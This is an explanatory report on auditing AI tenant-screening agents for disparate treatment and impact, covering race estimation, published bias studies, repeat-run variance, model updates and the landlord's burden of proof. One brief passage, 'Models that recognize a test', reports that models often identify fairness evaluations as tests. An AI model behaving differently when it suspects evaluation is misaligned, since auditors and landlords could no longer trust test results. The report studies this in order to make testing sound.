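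A vendor needs both tests because comparing only overall approval rates can miss disparate treatment. For example, an agent might approve white applicants at the rates above, 90% without a record and 20% with one, but approve Black applicants at only 85% and 15%. If 20% of the white applicants and 10% of the Black applicants have records, the agent approves 76% of white applicants and 78% of Black applicants. Black applicants have a slightly higher overall approval rate, although each of them has a lower chance of approval than a white applicant with the same file.

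### Estimating race when no one has recorded it

To compare approval rates by race, the vendor needs to know each applicant's race, but many landlords don't ask for it. Testers often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines the applicant's surname and address with census figures.

Suppose, leaving out other groups, that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that the applicant's neighborhood is home to three of every 10,000 Black Americans and one of every 10,000 white Americans. The method multiplies 40% by three and 60% by one, giving 1.2 and 0.6. Since 1.2 is two-thirds of the total, the applicant has an estimated 67% chance of being Black.

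The vendor can then label everyone above some cut-off as Black, or count this applicant as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. Both methods produce errors, which often make a disparity look smaller. In the larger test above, the true approval rates are 70% for white applicants and 58% for Black applicants. If one in five applicants labeled Black is really white, and one in twenty labeled white is really Black, the measured rates will be about 69% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 9, and the ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.87.

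That calculation assumes that the mislabeled applicants are typical of their groups, but they may not be. The method most easily identifies Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighborhoods. If they have lower incomes than other Black applicants, the agent will approve fewer of them, and the gap will look larger than it is. Chen, Kallus, Mao and colleagues found this kind of error in mortgage data when they estimated race from location alone (*Fairness Under Unawareness*, 2019). Labeling people by a cut-off generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. Counting each person as a fraction of each group, based on the estimated probabilities, tended to understate it.

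In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2024), McCartan, Fisher, Goldin and colleagues showed that errors in estimates of people's race are often related to the outcome being studied, which generally makes disparities look smaller than they are. They tested a correction on voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their own race. It reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

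Their correction assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for party registration but less safe for an agent that reads the applicant's name. A vendor that wants to use the correction should first run a paired test on surnames or hide the names from the agent.

Even better estimates of race can't replace asking people. A vendor could invite a sample of past applicants to state their race voluntarily, keep the answers away from the agent, and check how far off the vendor's estimates are for people the agent approved and for people it denied. Names and addresses are less useful for estimating other protected traits. An application that lists everyone who will live in the home usually shows whether there are children, but few files reliably record disability, so a vendor may be unable to measure disparities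 by disability without collecting new data.

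## What experiments on language-model screeners have found

Most experiments on language-model screeners are paired tests that change a sign of the applicant's race or sex, so they measure disparate treatment rather than disparate impact.

No published test appears to cover a complete tenant-screening agent, which would request documents, look up records, question the applicant and decide. The closest experiments cover one step of that work, or a similar decision about a loan or a job. In these experiments, some older models favored white applicants, while most models released since mid-2024 show either no clear gap or a small one in favor of Black applicants and women. The main exceptions come from mortgage tests.

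### Rental applications

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the test closest to tenant screening. Eighteen models from 12 developers rated an application for a $1,500-a-month apartment on a scale from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely approve). The applicant earned $60,000 a year and had a credit score of 680, good references, and no evictions or missed rent in five years. Chupilkin varied only the applicant's stated race, sex, age, citizenship and education. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, for 5,760 ratings.

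Black applicants scored 1.62 points higher than white applicants (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.04), and women scored 0.72 points higher than men. All 18 models rated Black applicants higher on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. Group averages ranged from 86.6 for white men without degrees to 90.2 for Black women with degrees.

The effect of these ratings on approvals depends on how a landlord uses them. The applicant's income is 3.3 times the rent, so the file easily meets most landlords' rules. A difference of 1.6 points would probably change no decisions if the landlord approves everyone who scores above 70, but it could decide close cases if the landlord ranks several good applicants for one apartment. The test included no applicants with an old eviction or a thin credit history, whose files require more judgment. It also stated race outright,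 which rental files rarely do.

### Leasing conversations

Many applicants talk to a leasing agent before they apply, and unequal treatment can start there. One form is steering, in which an agent directs people to different neighborhoods because of their race. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), which examines steering by language models in housing searches, describes a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 steered users by race. Its default recommendations were most like those it gave to white users. An agent that works for a large landlord can steer applicants through its choice of which buildings to mention, but one that leases a single building has no neighborhoods to choose between.

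A chatbot can also give some people worse answers because of how they write. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) presents a way to check for this and tries it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. It warns that collections of dialect text can also differ in formality and profanity, which may distort the comparison. A leasing vendor could ask its chatbot about the income requirement in two dialects, matched for politeness, and check whether both answers are correct.

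An applicant's name may also affect how an agent judges the tone of what they write. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models label texts for 39 tasks. Eighteen of them rated texts containing names associated with Black people as more aggressive. An agent makes a similar judgment when it reads an applicant's account of a dispute with a former landlord. A model could therefore rate Black applicants slightly higher on a clean file, as in Chupilkin's test, and still read their explanations less charitably.

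### Mortgage underwriting

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants. The gap was 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. The August 2025 version reports similar patterns in eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

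The size of the gap depended heavily on how the file revealed race. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) gave these results for GPT-4 Turbo in conference slides on the same project:

| Signal of race | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with a high or low share of Black residents | 0.3 points (not statistically significant) | 0.06 points |

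A tenant-screening agent usually receives names and addresses, so the last two rows are more relevant to it than the first. The paper equates the 8.5-point gap with a 52-point difference in credit score, but the slides give 120 points, which is what their regression implies.

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and newer models often favor minority applicants for loans instead. The 18 models Chupilkin tested also rated an application for a $10,000 loan, and on average they scored Black applicants 0.94 points higher, although Claude Sonnet 5 scored them lower. In one loan-approval test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 favored minority applicants by 0.060 and mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of its explanations. These results may differ from Bowen and colleagues' partly because Chupilkin's borrower had no late payments or defaults in five years, while Bowen and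 colleagues found the widest gaps among risky applicants.

### When the neighborhood changes

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders in five states had denied. One version listed the real neighborhood's minority population and relative income. The other used the figures for a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area, and kept everything about the applicant the same.

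On average, Llama-3.1-8B denied applications 12.0 percentage points more often when they listed the real neighborhood than when they listed a white one. The gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest single gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the real neighborhood and 34.0% with the white one.

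Mistral's decisions look almost even-handed, but its stated reasons differ by neighborhood. Among the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% when the application listed the real neighborhood and 7.7% when it listed the white one. The finance model cited credit history more often for minority neighborhoods in several states, even though the prompt contained no credit history. If a tenant-screening agent drafts denial letters, its vendor should compare the stated reasons as well as the decisions, because applicants can correct a wrong income figure but can't correct a reason like "Other".

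These gaps probably overstate what a current screening agent would do. The models are small, and three of them were not trained on the prompt format the researchers used. The files lacked credit scores and savings, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood. The prompt also stated the minority share as a number, which is far more explicit than a street address. Larger models might do better, but the researchers did not test them.

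This experiment does not include the applicant's race, so it does not clearly test either disparate treatment or disparate impact. It is closer to a test of disparate treatment because it changes the racial makeup of the neighborhood while holding the finances constant. Measuring disparate impact would also require knowing where applicants of each race live and how often the model denies them.

### A measurement of disparate impact

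In a test reported in their 2026 slides, Bowen and colleagues gave the model 1,000 loans that lenders had made in 2022, with the real credit scores and no sign of race. They then compared its recommended interest rates by the borrowers' recorded race and found that the rates averaged 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers. After they adjusted for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, the difference fell to 0.06 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

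A paired test would have missed the 0.30-point disparity, which came from differences in the borrowers' finances.

When the researchers told the model each borrower's race, the raw gap rose to 0.68 points, and 0.43 points remained after the same adjustment. The adjusted gap is evidence of disparate treatment. The Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment, but the sample had only 1,000 loans, so the true rates could differ by several points in either direction. Every borrower in the sample had already received a loan, so the result applies to price and not to denials.

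*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a specialized hiring model on accuracy and bias. Checking accuracy requires candidates whose suitability is already known, so this design is closer to a disparate-impact test than one that only swaps candidates' names.

### Hiring

Early hiring studies had conflicting results. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024), models wrote more than two million emails telling applicants whether they had got a job, and tended to favor white applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT scored résumés from women and Black candidates higher than similar ones from white men. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler and colleagues used applications for real teaching jobs in a large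 school district and found moderate gaps by race and sex that changed little when they reworded the task.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and each model marked each candidate yes or no. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Four showed no clear gap, and the other nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

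In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less evidence of disparities. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black-named candidates got slightly higher ratings but were 0.2 percentage points less likely to make the shortlist, and both differences could be due to chance. The experiment used only 12 basic applications for each task, so it covers few kinds of applicant.

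More detailed prompts can bring gaps back. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture, and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates to the prompts. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12% in models that included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked with simpler prompts, stopped working. Altering the model's internal representation of race and sex worked better, typically cutting the gap to below 1%. A vendor that rents a model through a provider's service usually cannot make that change.

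Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models inferred ethnicity from the languages listed on anonymized résumés, and gender from hobbies. They gave better results to Chinese and Caucasian men than to Malay and Indian women. A model wrote the résumés for a Singapore setting, so the size of the effect may be different for American renters. But rental files contain similar clues, especially if the screening agent reads the applicant's messages.

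### Why the results disagree

The comparison by Gao and colleagues shows that the age of the model explains some of the disagreement, but a single model can also give opposite results in different tests. In their hiring test, Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3.0 points, more than any other model. In the mortgage test by Agarwal and colleagues, the same model was 12 points more likely to deny an application when it came with a minority neighborhood. A vendor that ran only one of these tests would worry about either white applicants or Black and Hispanic applicants, depending on which test it chose.

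The two tests differ in the task, the signal and the information in the file, so we can't tell which of these caused the reversal. Bowen and colleagues isolated the signal better by using the same kind of file each time. Replacing a stated race with a name cut the approval gap from 8.5 points to 1.3.

Test results also depend on the outcome measured. A model can rate one group higher without approving more of its members, particularly if almost everyone is above the cut-off. In Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), models chose between a man and a woman in various situations. Most models chose women slightly more often for benefits such as loans and promotions, but chose men and women nearly equally often when deciding whom to evict or lay off. A screening test therefore needs to collect the same kind of output the agent will give in use, for example "approve",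 "approve with a larger deposit" or "decline" rather than a score out of 100.

### Different answers to the same file

All these experiments omit things that matter for an agent, including how much its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which a clinical agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs on the same prompt. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. Across six models, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

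Suppose a vendor runs a paired test on 1,000 applications, using a screening agent with the same 8.7% rate. The decisions would differ in about 87 pairs even if the agent ignored names. Those differences should fall about equally in both directions, so the vendor should look at the net difference rather than the total. Chance alone would usually produce a net difference below about 18 pairs, or 1.8 percentage points, so a net difference of 40 would be too large to dismiss as noise.

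To find the agent's own rate, the vendor has to run each file several times with the settings it sells. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero is supposed to make its answers repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. The vendor should also report how often decisions change between runs for each group. A real applicant usually gets only one run, so if more of the Black applicants have borderline files, more of them will get a decision that depends on luck.

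Comparing many groups at once can also make random variation look like a disparity. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) compared six groups defined by race and sex in *AgentFairBench*. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest groups by the usual difference between two identical runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity. They later proved that six groups with no real differences would give a ratio of about 2.25, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers. With the correct comparison, only a small effect in hiring remained, and names suggesting white men scored lowest. A vendor testing six groups should compare the gap between them with the gap across six repeated runs rather than two.

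### Errors that build up over several steps

An agent's small errors can add up. Suppose an agent takes five steps, such as checking identity, income and references, and an applicant has to pass all of them. If each step passes 98% of white applicants and 96% of Black applicants who reach it, 90% of the white applicants and 82% of the Black applicants will get through. A gap of two points at each step becomes a gap of about nine at the end. (The figures are invented, and they assume that passing one step doesn't affect the chance of passing the next.)

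Experiments suggest that this kind of buildup can happen, though none involved tenants. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) connected four language-model agents in a row and found that bias grew along the chain, and grew more when the agents saw more of the earlier discussion. An agent told to reflect on the previous answer reduced the bias, but a summarizer placed after that agent tended to increase the bias again. The study measured how lopsided the answers became, not how many people a landlord turns away.

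Summaries are a likely weak point in screening, because an agent that reads 30 pages of bank statements may pass only a paragraph to the step that makes the decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for bias in language models' summaries of résumés, and links how the models describe candidates to unstable hiring decisions. A paired test that starts from a finished summary would miss any bias introduced when the summary was written.

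A vendor should run the whole agent from the first document and save the output of each step. If the final decisions differ by race, it can swap the summaries within a pair, so that the decision step gets the summary written for the other name. If swapping the summaries also reverses the difference, the problem is in the summarizing step. That result would also help a plaintiff or a landlord identify the challenged practice.

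### Records the agent looks up

An agent that can choose its own searches may investigate some applicants more thoroughly than others. Suppose it runs a second eviction search on 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants with similar files, and 5% of those searches return someone else's record. It would attach a false eviction to 1.5% of the Black applicants and 0.5% of the white applicants, even if it treated every eviction record the same way.

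AgentFairBench tested models on hiring, lending and triage tasks, but none of its conditions ran a real tool or a process with several steps. In the condition that came closest, the model could ask for one more piece of information before deciding. The researchers recorded whether it asked, but never gave it an answer.

To test a tenant-screening agent, a vendor would need fixed copies of the record sources the agent searches. The vendor should log every search and document request and compare them between the two versions of each application. The copies should return realistic results, including records of other people with names similar to the applicant's, so the vendor can see whether the agent checks them equally carefully for each group. A test with empty search results would show whether the agent searches more for one group, but not how those searches affect the decision.

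### Changed instructions

Small changes to an agent's instructions can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", which removed the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 points to 0.14. Agarwal and colleagues got mixed results from similar instructions, as these average gaps in denial rates show:

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
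|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Be fair and follow lending law | – | 6.8 points |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 points | 3.8 points |

No instruction in the study reduced the gap in all four models, and the general request to be fair made the use of "Other" as a reason for denial more unequal. An instruction not to discriminate therefore needs testing like any other candidate for a less discriminatory alternative, and its presence is not evidence that the agent complies.

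By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions in two ways and found almost no effect. The new wording first appeared to shift the racial gap by 0.32 rating points, but the shift shrank to 0.01 after they discovered that the two groups had received different applications.

The experiment by Karvonen and Marks suggests paying particular attention to how selective the agent is told to be. In winter, a landlord might tell an agent to accept anyone who meets the criteria, and in summer, only the strongest applicants. The vendor should test both instructions using the landlord's real criteria and building descriptions, since a short laboratory prompt may not reveal a gap between groups.

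### Models that recognize a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Most of the evidence comes from alignment evaluations, which look for behavior such as deception, but Vohra and Ravikiran found the same suspicion in screening tests. They showed models four applications with identical content and asked in a separate session what the request had been for. In open-ended answers, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality.

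This doesn't prove that recognizing a test changed any decision. The models gave the same rank to applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. Still, a vendor can reduce the risk with little effort by mixing test files with ordinary ones and never showing the agent both versions of an application together.

### Model updates and when to test again

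Many vendors rent a model from another company, which can change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one test over 13 months. Models decided whether to invest in a startup and how much, with the founder's name and university varied. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later.

GPT-4.1's pattern of preferences had changed significantly, although the model's name and the prompts were exactly the same. The advantage it gave graduates of elite universities fell from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37, and the advantage it gave French names disappeared. Neither of these shifts remained significant under the strictest test, so the evidence for the overall change is stronger. A repeat five weeks later found little further change in GPT-4.1, but Claude Fable 5.1 changed noticeably over the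 same five weeks, from 0.71 to 0.88.

Replacing a model can also reduce bias in one decision while increasing it in another. DeepSeek's older model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap in amounts between the two groups shrank, so someone who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the newer model was fairer. An elite degree is not a protected trait, and none of these models was choosing tenants, but a landlord who relied on last year's test after the model was replaced would face the same problem.

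Facchini found that providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so even a vendor that changed nothing could end up using a different model. The vendor should record which model version answered each request, where the provider reports it, and test again when something changes.

| Change | What to run again |
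|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model or redirects requests | The whole test, including paired tests and approval rates |
| The vendor edits the instructions or adds a step | Paired tests from the first document, and approval rates on the same old applications |
| The vendor adds a record source or search tool | Searches and decisions by group, using realistic records |
| The landlord changes its criteria or how selective it is | Approval rates with the new settings, and paired tests if the agent's instructions change |
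| No known change | A small fixed set of files, at regular intervals |

The last row covers unannounced changes. Suppose a vendor reruns the same 500 files every week, and normally about 44 decisions differ from the week before. If 80 differ one week, chance is very unlikely to explain it. The vendor should then repeat the full test, because a count of changed decisions doesn't show which applicants are worse off.

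## Whether the agent predicts what the landlord needs to know

A landlord whose agent turns down more Black applicants than white ones can still win at step two by proving that the practice is necessary. Approval rates and paired tests don't help much with that, because they only compare applicants. The landlord needs evidence of how tenants behaved, such as who paid the rent and who damaged the apartment, and of whether the agent could have predicted it.

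### What the landlord has to prove

The landlord's interest must be substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory. In its explanation of the 2013 rule, HUD defined a substantial interest as a "core interest" directly related to what the organization does. The interest is legitimate if it is genuine and not a pretext, and nondiscriminatory if the justification does not itself discriminate based on a protected trait. Collecting rent would qualify for almost any landlord, but wanting tenants who "fit in" with the neighbors probably would not.

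HUD declined to name any interest that always qualifies. One commenter wanted it to approve increasing profits and minimizing costs, and another wanted it to presume that credit checks, rental history, income verification and court records were justified. HUD refused both requests because the answer depends on the facts of each case. A vendor therefore can't defend a credit check by pointing out that most landlords run one.

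HUD's 2011 proposal would have required a "manifest" relationship between the practice and the interest. HUD later replaced that vaguer wording with a ban on "hypothetical or speculative" justifications, which the 2023 rule kept. HUD wanted defendants to prove an actual need instead of relying on "speculation, hypothesis, generalization, stereotype, or fear". A common belief about who makes a bad tenant may itself be a stereotype about a protected group. If a landlord could rely on that belief alone, the stereotype could justify the disparity it produced.

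### How strict "necessary" is

HUD said it used "necessary" in its ordinary sense and refused to replace it with "rationally related". Some commenters had wanted the standard from *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that a practice did not have to be essential to an employer's business. Congress wrote "business necessity" into employment law in 1991, and HUD said its own standard was no more lenient than that.

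Courts have worded the test for a defendant's justification in different ways. In 2005, the Eighth Circuit asked for a "manifest relationship" to the defendant's objectives in one decision and asked whether the practice was "necessary to the attainment of" them in another. The Second and Third Circuits required a justification to serve a genuine interest "in theory and practice". In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court compared the defense to business necessity but said that defendants need "leeway to state and explain the valid interest served by their policies", as HUD recounted in 2023.

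Suppose a score reduces the share of tenants who miss rent from 11% to 10%. That might be enough to show a "manifest relationship". Under a stricter reading of "necessary", the landlord would also have to explain why it couldn't run its buildings with 11% of tenants missing rent. But taking "necessary" literally would make step three almost redundant, because a practice isn't necessary if a less harmful one works as well. A judge is therefore likely to require the score to be more than useful, but not indispensable. If HUD removes its rule, the older wordings will matter more, and a landlord that has prepared for the strictest of them will be safe under the others.

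### Three claims about an agent

A vendor that calls its agent "accurate" or "validated" could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the landlord's criteria | It declines everyone who earns less than three times the rent | A person checks a sample of decisions against the written criteria |
| The agent predicts an outcome | Tenants with low scores miss rent more often | Rent records, by score, for tenants whose data the vendor did not use to build the model |
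| The outcome matters to the landlord | Missed rent costs the landlord money | Accounts that show the loss after deposits, late fees and subsidies |

An agent can follow the criteria perfectly even if they are bad. If tenants who earn two and a half times the rent pay as reliably as those who earn three times, applying the higher minimum accurately does not justify it.

Predictions need closer scrutiny when the outcome depends partly on the landlord. TransUnion, a credit bureau, advertises scoring "designed to better predict eviction rates using credit histories". But one landlord may file for eviction five days after a missed payment, while another phones the tenant. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) forecasts which properties would have eviction filings, using past filings, neighborhood features and facts about the owners. With past filings alone, its model scored 0.76 on a scale where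 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding neighborhood features raised the score to 0.84. These results suggest that a filing reflects more than the tenant's reliability, but they don't prove that owners cause the filings, because tenants who struggle to pay may cluster in certain buildings.

Evidence that the outcome matters should show how much it matters. RealPage says a study valued its AI screening's better accuracy at $39 per unit per year, about 0.2% of the rent on an apartment that costs $1,500 a month. A court could well call the savings substantial for a landlord with 10,000 units, who would save $390,000 a year, but a landlord with 20 units would save $780 and have a harder argument.

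### The missing outcomes

Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have behaved as tenants, so a vendor that tests its agent only on accepted tenants can misjudge how well the agent predicts applicants' behavior.

Suppose a landlord has files on 1,000 past applicants. It accepted everyone without an eviction filing, but only 40 of the 200 people with one. (The figures are invented.)

| | Applicants | Accepted | Accepted tenants who missed rent |
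|---|---|---|---|
| No eviction filing | 800 | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Eviction filing | 200 | 40 | 4 (10%) |

Eviction filings didn't predict missed rent among these tenants, but staff chose most of the 40 because they had excellent references. If 30% of the 160 rejected applicants would have missed rent, that adds 48 people to the 4 tenants who did, and the true rate for everyone with a filing is 52 out of 200, or 26%. If only 10% of them would have missed rent, the true rate is 10%. The landlord's records are consistent with both rates.

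The error can also overstate the risk. Suppose staff had put most of the 40 in a building with broken heating, where many tenants withhold rent, and 12 of them missed payments. The building would make filings look three times as risky as they are.

A strict cut-off makes the problem worse. A landlord that requires a score of 600 can show that tenants at 620 pay less reliably than tenants at 720, but it has to justify rejecting applicants at 580, and it has never rented to anyone with that score. Wilder Research, which studied tenants in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, could not assess convictions for arson or major sex crimes, partly because most of the properties automatically rejected people convicted of some of these offenses.

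Several methods can narrow the uncertainty, if their assumptions hold.

| Method | What the landlord or vendor does | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Calculates the result if none of the rejected applicants would have missed rent, and again if all of them would have | None about the rejected applicants |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones | The file contains everything that affected both the decision and payment, and staff accepted some applicants of every kind |
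| Comparing managers | Compares tenants admitted by lenient and strict managers | Chance determines which manager gets an application, and managers treat tenants alike afterward |
| Outside records | Looks up how rejected applicants paid rent elsewhere | Applicants with such records resemble the others, and would have paid this landlord's rent as reliably |
| Random acceptance | Rents to a random sample of people the agent would reject | The sample is large enough, and staff treat these tenants like any others |

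In the example, the bounds for people with a filing run from 2% to 82%, which is too wide to help anyone.

Reweighting gives a single figure. Suppose 30 of the 40 accepted tenants with filings had strong references, and one of them missed rent. The other ten had weak references, and three missed rent. If all 160 rejected applicants also had weak references, reweighting assumes that 30% of them would have missed rent, which gives an estimate of 26% for the whole group of 200. But that 30% comes from only ten people, so the true rate among applicants with weak references could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

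Random acceptance relies least on guesswork, but it costs money. If the landlord rents to 50 of the 160 rejected applicants at random and 15 miss rent, the estimated rate of missed rent for the rejected group is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. A vendor with many customers could spread the cost among them. A landlord unwilling to accept applicants at random could lower its minimum score slightly for a year and track the people it would otherwise have rejected, although a change in the local economy might distort the comparison.

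The burden of proof at step two is on the landlord, so missing evidence generally hurts the landlord more than the plaintiff.

### What tenant records predict

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022) that there was no independent or publicly available evidence that screening reports reliably predict how tenants behave or reduce landlords' costs. It also found that documented checks of tenant risk models did not appear to be common, though they are normal in lending. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2023) told federal agencies that credit and eviction information shows how likely people are to pay on time and take care of the property. Both statements could be true, since vendors may hold good evidence that they don't publish, but a landlord in court has to produce that evidence.

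Past rent payments are probably the most relevant record for predicting missed rent. An analysis by Experian RentBureau, which sells rent payment data, found that applicants with one earlier rental debt defaulted at more than three times the average rate, MultifamilyBiz reports. Rent payments also helped distinguish lower-risk from higher-risk applicants with similar credit scores. However, the CFPB cites industry estimates that such histories cover only about 2% of renters. Most screening therefore relies on weaker substitutes. *A Home for Digital Equity* reports that Monica Douglas, a plaintiff in the SafeRent case, said her score was low because of one past eviction and debts unrelated to rent, despite 26 years of good history with a previous landlord.

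The best evidence on criminal records comes from *Success in Housing* (Warren 2019), a Wilder study of 10,509 households in apartments owned by four nonprofit landlords. About 14% of the tenancies ended badly, mostly because tenants violated the lease, left without notice or didn't pay rent. After adjusting for income, age, household type and other factors, Warren found no statistically significant link between bad outcomes and 11 of 15 types of conviction, including drunk driving, disorderly conduct and prostitution.

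For comparable households without a conviction, the expected rate of bad outcomes was 17%. These four types of conviction increased it:

| Conviction | Increase in bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| Major drug offense | 9 points |
| Property offense, such as theft | 6 points |
| Assault | 5 points |
| Fraud | 4 points |

The results for major drug offenses and assault were significant only at a looser threshold than the usual 5%. Warren also found no significant effect for misdemeanors more than two years old or felonies more than five years old. Household type mattered more than most convictions. Single adults with children were about 16 percentage points less likely to have a bad outcome than single adults under 65 without children.

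Warren could not adjust for employment, earlier housing problems or addiction, and argues that this probably exaggerates the effect of convictions. But the missing outcomes could make the effect look smaller than it is among all applicants, because managers may have accepted people with convictions only when the rest of the file was reassuring. Many of the buildings also offered support services, so the results may not apply to an ordinary private landlord. They are still much better evidence than a landlord's general worry about crime.

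There is even less evidence about danger to other tenants. In *Tenant Screening With Criminal Background Checks* (2022), Johnson, then a HUD research official, wrote that landlords had no validated tool for predicting whether an applicant would harm neighbors or property. Landlords often rely instead on studies of rearrest, which is a different outcome and also hard to predict. In a Florida study of nearly 6,000 people released before trial, only 12.5% of those a widely used tool rated high risk were rearrested for a violent offense.

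### Errors in the records

A record can predict something about an applicant only if it is accurate and belongs to that applicant. The CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction court records in which 22% of state cases were ambiguous or false. Screening companies and their suppliers collect records from more than 13,000 courts, often automatically. Some companies have matched records to people by last name and first initial. Checking a record by hand can cost seven times as much as an automated search, so most companies do it only after a dispute or when a landlord asks.

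Federal regulators have sued over such errors. In 2018 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that RealPage's reports linked some applicants to other people's criminal records, and the company paid $3 million to settle. A complaint against AppFolio alleged that it failed to stop the same case from appearing more than once in a report. An agent that counts cases would then count one eviction twice.

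Validation can easily miss these errors. Suppose that 30% of people who really have an eviction miss rent, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that 22 of every 100 eviction records are matched to the wrong person. The group with records would still miss rent 26% of the time, so the record would look like a good predictor. Yet 22 of every 100 people rejected because of it would be ordinary applicants with someone else's eviction. A vendor needs to check a sample of records against the court files as well as comparing them with rent payments.

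### A low credit score and a voucher

Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500 and a voucher pays 69% of that, as Mary Louis's did, so the tenant owes $465. Suppose also that 20% of tenants with low credit scores miss a month's payment in a year, compared with 8% of those with high scores, and that the voucher doesn't change those rates. (The rates are invented.) The expected loss is $93 for a low-score tenant with a voucher and $120 for a high-score tenant without one. The score predicts missed payments correctly, but a landlord who chose by score would reject the tenant with the lower expected loss.

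The landlord could answer that a missed payment leads to other costs, such as legal fees and empty weeks. If these average $1,000 per missed payment, the expected loss rises to $293 for the voucher holder and $200 for the other tenant. The landlord's accounts would show which calculation is right. The landlord might also argue that a poor credit history shows unwillingness to pay, which a subsidy can't fix. To prove that, it would need data on how often voucher holders with different credit scores fail to pay their own share of the rent.

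Chi Chi Wu (2026) of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, calls credit checks on voucher holders "especially illogical" because the government pays most of the rent. HUD also concluded in 2020 that extremely low-income families are a lower credit risk than credit models predict. That supports a plaintiff who challenges a general credit score, but it doesn't show how well a particular vendor's score works.

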